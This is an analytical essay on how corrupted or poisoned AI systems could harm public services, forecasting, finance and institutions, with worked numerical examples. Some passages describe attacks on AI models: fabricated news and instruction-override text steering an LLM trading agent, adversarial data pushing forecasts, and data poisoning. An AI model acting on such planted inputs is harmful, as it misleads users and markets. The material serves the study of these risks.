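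Some critics object to governments scoring poor people for suspicion at all, and better testing does not answer that objection. In an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, one of them, de Zwart, regards Smart Check as a threat to welfare recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove.

### Electricity and weather forecasts

Infrastructure operators allocate power, repair crews and emergency supplies according to forecasts. Here too, a small error can matter most near the threshold for a decision. If a city opens cooling centres when the forecast reaches 35°C, a forecast that is half a degree too low will keep them closed when the temperature reaches 35.2°C, but will make no difference at 30°C or 40°C.

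Whether a forecast is too high or too low can also affect how much harm the error does. Suppose a grid operator will need 40,000 megawatts for an hour, but its forecast is 2% too low. It must find another 800 megawatts at short notice. If these cost $100 more per megawatt-hour than power bought in advance, the error costs $80,000. If the operator takes them from a reserve of 1,000 megawatts, only 200 are left in case a power station fails. A forecast that is 2% too high wastes money on unneeded capacity but does not usually put the supply at risk.

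Experiments have shown that manipulated data can cause such errors. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Tan and Zhang assumed an attacker who could alter the temperature data that a forecasting system receives from outside, but who knew nothing about the forecasting model or the grid. This attacker could push forecasts of electricity demand up or down. Possible consequences included higher operating costs and deliberate power cuts to keep the grid stable.

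Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, tested the kind of AI model behind Google's GenCast. Changing less than 0.1% of the measurements was enough to make it forecast hurricanes, heatwaves and heavy rain that the true data did not support. This is comparable to tampering with the data from one weather satellite, which would require far more access than an ordinary outsider has.

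Both experiments changed the data given to a working model and did not tamper with its training. They were run only on computers, so they do not show that an attack would get past a real operator's checks. Like military supply forecasts, these forecasts are easy to check in normal conditions, because operators learn the actual demand or temperature within hours or days. A forecast that was too low only during extreme heat would be harder to detect, because there would be few such days to compare.

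### From accident to attack

The accidental cases support part of the argument about data poisoning, because they show that a skew in a public system can last for years, affect tens of thousands of people and pass ordinary accuracy tests. If an attacker managed to produce a similar skew, there is no good reason to expect officials to find it much sooner.

These cases provide little evidence that an outsider could produce a chosen skew. The skew came from the prediction target in the American algorithm, partly from an input in the Dutch model, and from a rule in Michigan's system. People inside the organisations, or their suppliers, made those choices, and someone who could only post material on the public web could not have changed them. An insider, a supplier or an intruder with access to the case records might be able to produce a chosen skew, but each would need to know how the system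 worked and how a change would affect its outputs. The researchers in the warfarin experiments had such access, since they could put false records directly into the training data.

Hershkovitz illustrates data poisoning with four cases: the warfarin research, the Pravda network, manipulation of Wikipedia and the large image collection LAION, and Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users taught to misbehave in 2016. None involved a working system for allocating public services.

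The accidental skews may also have lasted for reasons that would not help an attacker. In the Netherlands and Michigan, the errors brought in money and fitted what officials already believed about fraud, so the agencies had little incentive to look for them. A hostile skew that approved too many claims would cost the government money and might attract attention sooner. But an attacker could try to design a skew to escape detection, which nobody did in the accidental cases, and could choose one that matched an agency's existing suspicions.

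Parents in the Netherlands and claimants in Michigan knew that they had been wrongly accused, even if they did not know why, and their complaints eventually exposed the systems. Patients who never hear about a care programme do not know that there is anything to appeal against. An attack that quietly denied people help would therefore probably last much longer than one that openly accused them.

### Comparisons with human decisions

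People also allocate help unfairly, so here, as in intelligence analysis, the useful comparison is between the software and the process it would replace.

Amsterdam compared its Smart Check model with its caseworkers. Under the old process, caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, but less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. The first version of Smart Check was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers, and the adjusted version initially looked fairer. Because the model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, the city could not tell which would have done better on the same applications.

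In the American hospital, doctors could have corrected the algorithm's scores but did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each level of risk. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level raised the simulated figure to 26.9%. A better prediction target could therefore have increased the share of Black patients much more than the doctors' review did, although the simulation left out practical reasons why some patients did not enrol.

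Removing MiDAS from the final decision does not seem to have made the Michigan agency's decisions reliable. In the year to September 2016, after the agency had stopped making automatic fraud findings, administrative judges reversed or modified its decisions in 41% of cases. This figure is not an ordinary human error rate, because the cases were not a random sample of the agency's work and claimants often brought new evidence to their hearings.

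Without a summary, care records may go unread. Rickman cites cases in which people suffered avoidable harm because workers did not know important details in their records. A somewhat skewed summary could leave a care manager better informed than no summary, though an equally convenient but less skewed one would be better.

A scoring model also applies the same skew to every application, and may apply it again on appeal if the appeal relies on the same score. Twenty caseworkers may each have prejudices, but these will differ to some extent, so an applicant whom one caseworker treats unfairly may get a fairer hearing from another on appeal. The model's uniformity can, however, make a skew easier to correct once someone has found it. The American manufacturer could test a new target on millions of patients, whereas changing how thousands of doctors judge need would take much longer.

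## Financial and administrative failures under stress

A bank or public agency is under stress when conditions are unusual, staff have little time, and a failure in one place quickly causes failures elsewhere. Examples include a market crash, a bank run, and a flood that makes thousands of people claim emergency aid on the same day. Hershkovitz expects corrupted outputs to do the most harm at such moments. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where traders' reactions to false information appear in prices within seconds.

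### Why stress makes errors more costly

Models learn least about rare events because their training data contains few examples of them. Suppose a lender trains a credit model on a million past loans, of which 20,000 date from a recession. If 1,000 of the recession records are false, they make up only 0.1% of the training data but 5% of the data on recessions. If these false records double the model's error rate on recession loans from 10% to 20%, its overall error rate in a test on typical past loans will rise by only 0.2 percentage points. In the next recession, every new loan will be a recession loan, so the lender will face the full ten-point increase.

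Stress also uses up spare capacity. Suppose a bank's software raises 1,000 fraud alerts a day and its investigators can review 1,100. A fault that adds 5% more alerts, all of them false, makes little difference, because the investigators can still review all 1,050. In a crisis, honest customers behave unusually and criminals take advantage, so the software would raise 1,100 alerts a day even without the fault. The fault now adds 55 alerts a day that nobody has time to review, and after 30 days 1,650 are waiting.

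Investigators with a backlog may follow the software's ranking, since people seem to rely on AI more when they are short of time. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warns in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that automation bias can weaken human oversight and that models trained on historical data may perform badly in new market conditions. The second risk applies to sound models as well as corrupted ones.

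### Credit, fraud and risk models

Some banks use AI to decide applications for credit cards and car loans, and others use it to monitor existing borrowers. The Financial Stability Board describes a regional bank whose models identified more than 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022 at least three months before the borrowers had trouble paying. The bank offered help early, and over 80% of the borrowers it had identified as at risk avoided default. These results come from one bank, and they do not show how many healthy businesses the models wrongly flagged or how the models would perform in a deep recession.

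Mistakes in lending can take months or years to appear, and some never do. A lender finds out when it has approved a bad loan, but not when it has rejected someone who would have repaid. A credit model skewed against one group could therefore look accurate for a long time. If many lenders used similar models, the same people might be unable to borrow anywhere. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, warns that weaknesses common to many firms' models could cut some households and businesses off from services.

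The usual signs of fraud become less reliable during a crisis, when honest people may empty their savings accounts or send large sums to relatives abroad. A model skewed towards suspicion would freeze accounts when customers most need their money, while one skewed the other way would let criminals' payments through. AI can still help with this work. At one large international bank, an AI agent that proposes new detection rules has helped to write or update three-quarters of the rules for card fraud, and the bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year. Staff approve every rule before the bank uses it, which would be harder to keep up if the agent proposed hundreds in a day.

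Risk models estimate how much a bank could lose. Suppose a bank's daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $10 million. The bank sets its loss limit at 2.33 standard deviations, or $23.3 million, which losses should exceed on only 1% of days. If a fault makes the model estimate the standard deviation at $9 million, the limit falls to about $21 million and losses exceed it on 1.8% of days. That is four or five trading days a year instead of two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

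If a crisis tripled the true standard deviation to $30 million while the model still relied on data from calmer years, losses would exceed the faulty limit on 24% of days and the correct one on 22%. Nearly all of the failure would come from the crisis. The missing $2.4 million could still decide whether a weak bank survives, but investigators would have trouble separating its effect from that of the crisis. Stress can therefore make corruption both more harmful and harder to recognise.

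Hershkovitz lists several ways data poisoning could affect finance. For example, it could make fraud-detection models approve illegal payments, or make trading algorithms behave in ways an adversary can exploit for profit. In the most serious scenario, a hostile state would use poisoned models to create a shortage of ready money at a politically sensitive time. Hershkovitz gives no examples of these happening.

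### False news and fast markets

False news has briefly moved markets. On 23 April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army, hackers who supported the Syrian government, took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Within three minutes, companies in the S&P 500 share index lost an estimated $136 billion in value (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes*), about 1% of their total. The AP and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices returned to near their earlier level within minutes.

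On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3%. The local fire department said there had been no explosion, and the index recovered within minutes.

In both cases, people near the supposed explosion could see that nothing had happened, and markets were otherwise fairly calm. Officials would take longer to deny a false report during a real attack, when they might not yet know which reports were true. Despite the quick recovery, investors who sold at the bottom, some through automatic orders, kept their losses.

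### AI agents that trade on news

In 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents that trade shares for them, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. Wang and Saxena built a simple agent of this kind on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent received price data and news about one of 15 US companies and decided whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. With ordinary news, it made the same decision in all 150 repeat runs.

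Fabricated news changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions, the method most security tests for language models use, worked in only 14%. False news is harder to guard against because the agent is supposed to act on news. Some fabricated reports changed the decision every time, but the same claims had no effect without superficial signs of credibility. The agent therefore seemed to respond more to how a report looked than to whether anyone had confirmed it.

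Larger models were not much better at resisting the most concrete false claims. GPT-4o acted on 93% of them, and GPT-5 did no better, although newer models have since replaced both. When several agents debated the decision, the false claims still succeeded 74% of the time, but this fell to 9% when one agent weighed the others' reports. The way researchers test a model can also hide its weakness. One model ignored every false item labelled as an attack, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared unlabelled among real news.

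*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, which produced mixed results. In one, 69% of fabricated items reached an agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. In another, researchers altered headlines on a single day in ways that human readers were unlikely to notice, which reduced a simulated trading system's annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 in the worst case. The review also found that studies of these systems rarely record which inputs led to each decision, so an auditor might be unable to trace a bad trade to a false report.

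All of these were simulations, and a changed decision does not by itself mean a market crash. Wang and Saxena's agent typically committed about $16,000 when an attack succeeded. If 10,000 customers ran identical agents, one false report could trigger $160 million of trades in the same direction. That would hardly affect Apple's share price, because billions of dollars of its shares trade each day, but it could sharply move a small company's share price.

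Professional traders are more cautious than these retail products might suggest. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in believing this, but the Financial Stability Board also found little evidence of firms using generative AI for fully autonomous trading.

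### What financial regulators expect

Regulators worry more about many firms making the same bad trade than about one firm making it. The Financial Stability Board's four main concerns about AI are dependence on a few suppliers, correlations in markets, cyberattacks, and weaknesses in models, data and governance.

The Bank of England's warnings about AI have become more urgent over 2026. In April, Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told MPs that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow rapidly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). She rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. In June she said that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded alike to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank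 of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). She also doubted that a person could approve every action an agent takes (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*).

By November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was warning that agents could speed up deposit withdrawals and leave banks and regulators less time to react. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considered the use of agents limited in the most important financial functions. In a survey published in October, 80% of firms used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% used agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

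The committee is concerned that AI agents could destabilise a market even if each one worked as intended. A trading firm that sells because prices are falling may limit its losses, but if every firm does so, prices fall further. A false report could set off the same process, although regulators have not yet seen AI agents cause a crisis this way. The Bank and the Bank for International Settlements are studying the possibility in Project Logos, which uses AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets.

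### When several systems make the same mistake

Using many different models would reduce this risk if their errors were independent, but correlated errors cancel out less, as in the ammunition example. For n systems whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of r between each pair, the earlier formula for the variance of the average can be written as:

variance of one system × (r + (1 − r)/n)

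If ten systems are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their average is √0.1, or about 0.32, of a single system's. If the correlation r is 0.6, it falls only to √(0.6 + 0.04) = 0.8, so the ten systems are about as good as 1.6 independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, since even a thousand would leave the standard deviation at 0.77. Averaging would not reduce any skew that all the systems share.

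*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, using 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models in the smaller group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

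Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some agreement is to be expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A few of the official answers may also be mistaken, so good models would agree on correct answers that were marked wrong. These explanations probably don't account for all of the agreement. Kim and colleagues cite concurrent work by Goel and colleagues, which also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. In the November 2026 exam of easy questions, most of the models failed the same variant of a spatial puzzle.

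Another of Kim and colleagues' experiments comes closer to measuring the r in the formula than these agreement rates, which are a different quantity. They had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, then compared the results with ratings of their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. The true figure may be lower, because an unusual human rating would make both models appear wrong in the same direction.

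The researchers then simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the employers had picked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. But 20 employers who judged applicants perfectly would all choose the same quarter and reject the other 75%. Being rejected everywhere is therefore unfair only if the models are wrong, and the simulation alone does not show how often they were.

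Correlated errors also make it harder for one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade other models' answers, the grader marked wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models. A bank or agency that buys a second model as a safeguard should first measure how often the two fail on the same cases.

### One model in several agencies

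Agencies that share a model also share its faults, which is the "one-to-many" risk that Hershkovitz describes. Suppose a visa office, a benefits agency and an emergency call centre each have a 2% chance in any year that their model develops a serious fault. If they share a model, a fault in it affects all three.

| | Three independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one agency is affected | 5.9% | 2% |
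| Chance that all three are affected | 0.0008% | 2% |
| Average number of agencies affected per year | 0.06 | 0.06 |

When three agencies share a model, a year with any fault is less likely, but a year in which all three have a fault is 2,500 times more likely. This matters because agencies can help one another only if some of them are still working normally. If each affected agency needs 50 extra staff to handle cases by hand and the government can spare 60, it can cope with one failure but not three.

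A fault might not affect every agency, because the agencies would probably fine-tune the model differently and give it different documents. In the earlier experiment with brand preferences, fine-tuning removed most of a planted skew. A more basic fault, such as regularly mistranslating one dialect, could spread further. Speakers of that dialect might have trouble with a visa, a benefit claim and an emergency call. Hershkovitz does not identify a government where this has happened.

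Sharing a model also has advantages. Three agencies can pay for more thorough testing together than separately, and one correction can fix a problem for all of them. But if officials merely suspect that the model is corrupted, they may have to switch it off in all three agencies at once, possibly during an emergency.

In 2024, about a third of AI uses in British financial firms came from outside suppliers, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). British regulators can directly oversee suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system, but only after the Treasury designates them as critical. As of April 2026, it had not designated any.

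### Whom the public blames

Hershkovitz writes, without citing a source, that people blame institutions rather than algorithms when digital services fail. In this view, a hostile state could use corrupted software to make citizens lose confidence in their government, especially during a crisis.

The cases described earlier are broadly consistent with this. The Dutch benefits scandal brought down a government, claimants in Michigan sued the state, and the false police intelligence in Birmingham led to an investigation of the chief constable and members of his force. But officials in all three cases had made serious mistakes of their own. The public may have blamed the authorities because they deserved it, so these cases do not show how people would react if an outsider secretly corrupted a carefully run system.

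An experiment could test this by describing the same wrongful decision to several groups, attributing it to a caseworker in one, faulty software in another and a foreign attack in a third. It would also need to measure whether people then trusted other services less, because an attacker would gain much more from damaging trust in emergency warnings than from making people angry at a visa office.

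If citizens hold the government responsible for its software, ministers have a reason to test it and compensate people it harms. A government that succeeded in blaming the supplier might keep more of the public's trust but have less reason to fix the problem.

### Why markets correct errors faster

Markets have several protections against sudden errors, including circuit breakers. US exchanges normally halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close for the day. Circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. But the fall after the false White House report was far too small to trigger a halt, so the recovery depended on traders learning the truth and buying.

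Traders had a good reason to find out quickly, because anyone who bought at the lowest point in 2013 and sold a few minutes later could have made about 1%. Investors also seem able to discount weak information. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* describes a study of about 76,000 articles on the investment site Seeking Alpha. Trading volume rose by 8.0% in the minutes after an AI-assisted article appeared, compared with 15.6% after one written by a human alone. AI also helped contributors cover more companies, which made shares easier to trade. But the articles were not deliberately false, so the study does not show that investors would recognise a well-made fake.

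These protections are weaker in a crisis, when the investors who would normally buy underpriced shares may be short of cash or may rely on models with the same flaw. They also do little for lending, because an ordinary loan has no price that changes by the second and nobody profits directly by finding an applicant a bank wrongly rejected.

Public administration has even fewer such protections. Some lawyers earn fees by challenging wrongful decisions, and appeals, courts and ombudsmen can correct them, but all of these are slow. The faulty system in Michigan ran for about two years and the one in the Netherlands for about five, while the false share prices lasted only minutes.

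An agency could create its own circuit breaker, which would pause automated refusals when there are unusually many. Suppose it decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and normally refuses 20% of them. Chance alone would usually change the daily number of refusals by about 13 (√(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8)), so the agency could set the limit at 250 a day. This would catch a sudden fault but not a small skew, and it would often be triggered by mistake in a crisis, when applicants differ from usual.

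A pause would also do more harm than it does in a market. Investors can usually wait 15 minutes to sell their shares, but someone who has lost their home in a flood may need money that day, and an emergency call centre cannot stop answering the phone. The agency would need a simpler way to keep working during the pause, such as making small provisional payments to everyone who applies and checking the claims later. It would also need enough trained staff to take over, which an agency that used AI to reduce its workforce may no longer have.

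## How small effects accumulate

Hershkovitz argues that the effects of dormant poisoning "accumulate quietly" until they weaken a government's ability to judge and act, but does not measure this. Small effects can accumulate in three ways. A constant error can cause growing losses, as when a brigade's reserve fell by 600 shells in 60 days because a forecast was 10 shells a day too low. Errors can also enter the data used to produce later outputs. Finally, the institution can change if its staff lose skills or stop keeping the records that would have exposed a mistake.

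### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose an agency updates its estimate of a foreign army's size every month, and each update adds a new error of 1%, always in the same direction. Some of the previous month's error also remains:

next error = g × current error + 1%

Here g is the fraction of the current error that survives into the next round. Starting from an accurate estimate, the results are:

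| g | Error after 12 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | Settles at 2% |
| 0.8 | 4.7% | Settles at 5% |
| 1 | 12% | Grows by 1 point every round |
| 1.1 | 21.4% | Grows faster and faster |

When g is below 1, the error settles at 1%/(1 − g). If analysts counted the army afresh every month, g would be 0. If they copied the old figure and changed only what new reports contradicted, g would be close to 1. This happened with the database entry for the school in Minab, where staff reviewed the building several times and left the old classification in place each time. For g to exceed 1, something must make old errors worse, such as a model that exaggerates patterns in its training data.

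Fresh observations and good reviewers both lower g. If 90% of the old figure carries over and reviewers remove a tenth of its error, g is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the error settles at about 5%. If the reviewers stop catching errors, g rises to 0.9 and the error settles at 10%. A modest loss of reviewing skill can therefore nearly double the long-run error, even if the software gets no worse.

As with the ammunition forecasts, random errors would partly cancel. If each round added an error of about 1% in a random direction, the total after 12 rounds with g at 1 would typically be √12%, or about 3.5%, instead of 12%. In a real agency, g would probably fall as the error grew, because people are more likely to question an estimate that is 20% out than one that is 2% out.

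### Police patrols that follow their own records

Feedback is strongest when a decision determines which data an agency collects next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines software that sends officers to the areas with the most recorded crime. Officers can discover crime only where they patrol, so the crimes they find add to the records for those areas, and the software sends more patrols there.

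The researchers represented this with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where an officer goes. The ball is then returned, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start, so it need not settle at half each. If their crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second neighbourhood eventually gets all the patrols.

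This happens because the number of crimes found depends on both the crime rate and the number of patrols. In a simplified version, a department starts with an equal split and reallocates its patrols every month in proportion to the last month's discoveries. Each month multiplies the ratio of patrols by 11/10, just as a g of 1.1 multiplies an old error. After a year the ratio is about 3.1 to 1, and 76% of patrols go to a neighbourhood with 52% of the crime. This would look like a success in the department's figures, because officers keep finding crime where the software sends them.

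Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. A split based on estimated crime would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the neighbourhood with more crime of the two studied, but the simulated system ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where officers are, reduced the error but did not remove it.

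Filtering the records worked better. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the department ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. With this correction, the simulated patrols settled close to the right split. The researchers got a similar but noisier result with PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used until 2020.

These results came from simulations, which assumed that officers find crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true crime rates. The correction might fail if they do not. But other agencies have the same gap in their data. A fraud office learns only about the claims it investigates, and an intelligence agency that points its satellites at sites with interesting histories will learn little about other sites.

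### Bias that passes between people and AI

Human judgements can also pass through a model and influence other people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested this with the sets of happy and sad faces described earlier. Half of the sets were more sad than happy, but an initial group of 50 people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on this group's 5,000 answers, and the model chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

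A new group of 50 people, who had shown no overall bias beforehand, then worked with the model. On each trial they gave their own answer before seeing the model's. The share of "more sad" among their own answers rose from 51% in the first 50 trials to 61% in the last 50. A bias of 3 percentage points had grown to 15 points in the model and 11 in the new group. When people took the model's place in the chain, the bias did not grow.

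The model exaggerated the bias because its training answers were inconsistent, with only 63% of them correct. When the researchers used correct answers and switched enough of them to create a 3-point bias, the model's bias was also 3 points. When they used random answers with the same slight bias, the model chose "more sad" every time. Nothing in the faces predicted those answers, so the best guess was always the more common answer. Agencies that train models on subjective labels, such as Amsterdam's records of which welfare applications were "investigation-worthy", risk the same exaggeration.

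The experiment covered only one cycle of the loop, because the researchers did not train another model on the new group's answers. They also did not test how long the effect lasted. The first group had partly corrected its own bias without help, as its share of "more sad" answers fell from 57% in the opening trials to 52% afterwards. Learning from a model can also make people more accurate. In another experiment, people estimated what share of moving dots were moving to the right, and working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

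More recent evidence is mixed on whether such biases keep growing. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that each generation of models will absorb the biased decisions that earlier ones encouraged. It cites hiring experiments in which people copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting biases of people and language models across categories of question. The correlation between them was 0.87 before ChatGPT appeared and −0.28 afterwards. The earlier correlation suggests that the models had learned existing human biases. If forecasters had then adopted the models' errors, the correlation should have stayed high. Its fall suggests that they did not, although changes in the questions could also explain it. The paper warns that a model may confirm a bias that a person would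 otherwise have corrected.

Keeping people in the process may help. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI models revised one another's stories and lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and models balanced creativity and diversity better.

### Models trained on model output

The loop is more direct when developers train a model on text or images from earlier models. Researchers call the resulting decline "model collapse". As *Context Collapse* (2026) explains, information about rare cases disappears first, and later the outputs become too narrow to reflect the variety of the original data.

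Suppose 1% of an agency's fraud reports describe an unusual scheme, and each new model learns only from 100 reports written by the previous one. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the scheme is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Once that happens, later models cannot learn about the scheme from these reports, and its absence will not look like an error to readers.

Adding real data can limit how much error accumulates. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models learn only from model output, but that keeping real data and adding more in each generation can reduce the problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of the first result and argues that even 1% real data makes a fundamental difference. The simple model gives an idea of why. If all the old error carries over, g is 1 and the error grows without limit. Replacing 1% of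 the data with real data lowers g to 0.99, which limits the total error to 100 times the error added in one round. That limit is still so high that an agency would want much more than 1% real data.

Some results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers define collapse differently, as *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes. Some use the term for a decline that continues until the model is useless. That paper uses the term for any result significantly worse than the same amount of real data would have produced. Real data could therefore prevent the first kind of collapse without preventing the second.

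Selecting training data carefully also helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on 40,000 images selected from a mixture of 10,000 synthetic and about 43,000 real ones performed far better than a model trained on 40,000 chosen from it at random. But choosing outputs by human feedback, which can prevent collapse, can also move later models towards the choosers' preferences, according to *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026). An office that trained its model only on drafts its managers had approved might avoid collapse and still build in the managers' assumptions.

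Leading models have continued to improve even though the web now contains a lot of AI-generated text, so training on some synthetic data does not inevitably cause collapse. A small agency archive may be more vulnerable than the web, particularly if AI drafts most of the new reports and the agency uses them to fine-tune the next model. The agency could reduce the risk by labelling AI drafts and keeping the original cables, photographs and application forms.

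### Loss of skill and independent records

People who can do a task without AI can more easily notice when the AI is wrong. The best evidence on whether they lose the ability to work without it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats the drop as a warning sign rather than proof, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

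Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. These are the shares of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
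|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly after AI was introduced, but the study could have missed a moderate loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In contrast to Budzyń's study, a smaller one, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reported that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later examinations.

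People who use AI may lose skill, and the risk may depend on how much of the task they do themselves. A doctor using AI still guides the camera and looks at the screen, but an analyst who starts from a finished draft may get much less practice. The article on AI in the CIA's journal describes analysts turning from the "sole sensemaker" into judges of machine output, and notes that current policy does not explain how to keep their skills from deteriorating. The article does not measure whether analysts have lost skill.

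The Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues and the Norwegian study both depended on records of work done without AI. An agency that uses AI in every case stops creating such records. Suppose caseworkers see a risk score before they decide and follow it 95% of the time. If the agency later tests the score against their decisions, it will find 95% agreement no matter how accurate the score is. Training a new model on those decisions would pass on the old model's mistakes as if they were human judgements.

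An agency could have staff decide a random 2% of cases without seeing the AI's output. With 10,000 cases a year, that would provide 200 independent decisions and give staff some regular practice. But if the AI normally improves decisions, the people in those 200 cases may get worse decisions.

### Stuxnet and fast16

States have used software to cause slow, hidden damage before. Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz run at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Reversemode's *inside fast16s physics sabotage engine* (2026) identifies the target as the IR-1, an early Iranian model. These machines often broke anyway, so engineers had innocent explanations for the failures. Outside analysts estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and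 early 2010, but it continued to enrich uranium.

A less famous program is closer to a corrupted decision-support system, because it falsified calculations instead of breaking machines. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that changed the results of high-precision engineering software. The attackers in effect correlated errors on purpose by making the malware spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a second computer could get the same wrong answer.

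Symantec's later analysis, *Fast16*, found that the malware interfered only with certain full-scale explosive simulations, almost certainly for nuclear weapons research. Other work with the same software would have produced correct results, which makes this a form of dormant corruption. SentinelOne and Reversemode both point to possible links with Iran, but the public evidence does not show who received the false results or how much they delayed any weapons programme.

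Users may have noticed the malware's effects. It could reduce some values to a tenth of their true size, and Symantec thinks an expert might have spotted inconsistencies with other results. The attackers tailored it to as many as ten versions of the simulation software. They added support for one older version after a newer one, possibly because users had seen something wrong and gone back to the older version.

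Both programs had to run on the target's computers, which requires far more access than publishing false articles for a model to ingest. They altered working software, not a model's training data. They therefore support the claim that states want this kind of slow sabotage, and will spend years on it, more than the claim that data poisoning can achieve it.

### Do the effects stay quiet?

An error that keeps growing usually becomes easier to see. It can stay hidden if people check it against records that contain the same error, as in the policing simulations, or if each loss is small and nobody adds them up. Otherwise, four things tend to correct it: outcomes that contradict the output, audits, rivals who gain from finding mistakes, and replacement of the model. Judging by the cases described so far, their strength varies widely:

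| Setting | Outcomes | Audits | Rivals | Model replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Weak, because many judgements never get a clear answer | Moderate for sources and reasoning, weak for small skews | Moderate if agencies disagree, weak if they share a model | Moderate, because old reports remain in the archive |
| Military planning | Strong for routine supplies, weak for a future war | Weak when staff are rushed | Strong in war, but the enemy's corrections cost lives | Weak if an old database feeds the new model |
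| Public services | Strong when people know they were harmed, weak when they do not | Strong with full data, but rare | Weak, because applicants have no other agency to try | Weak if rules and past decisions carry over |
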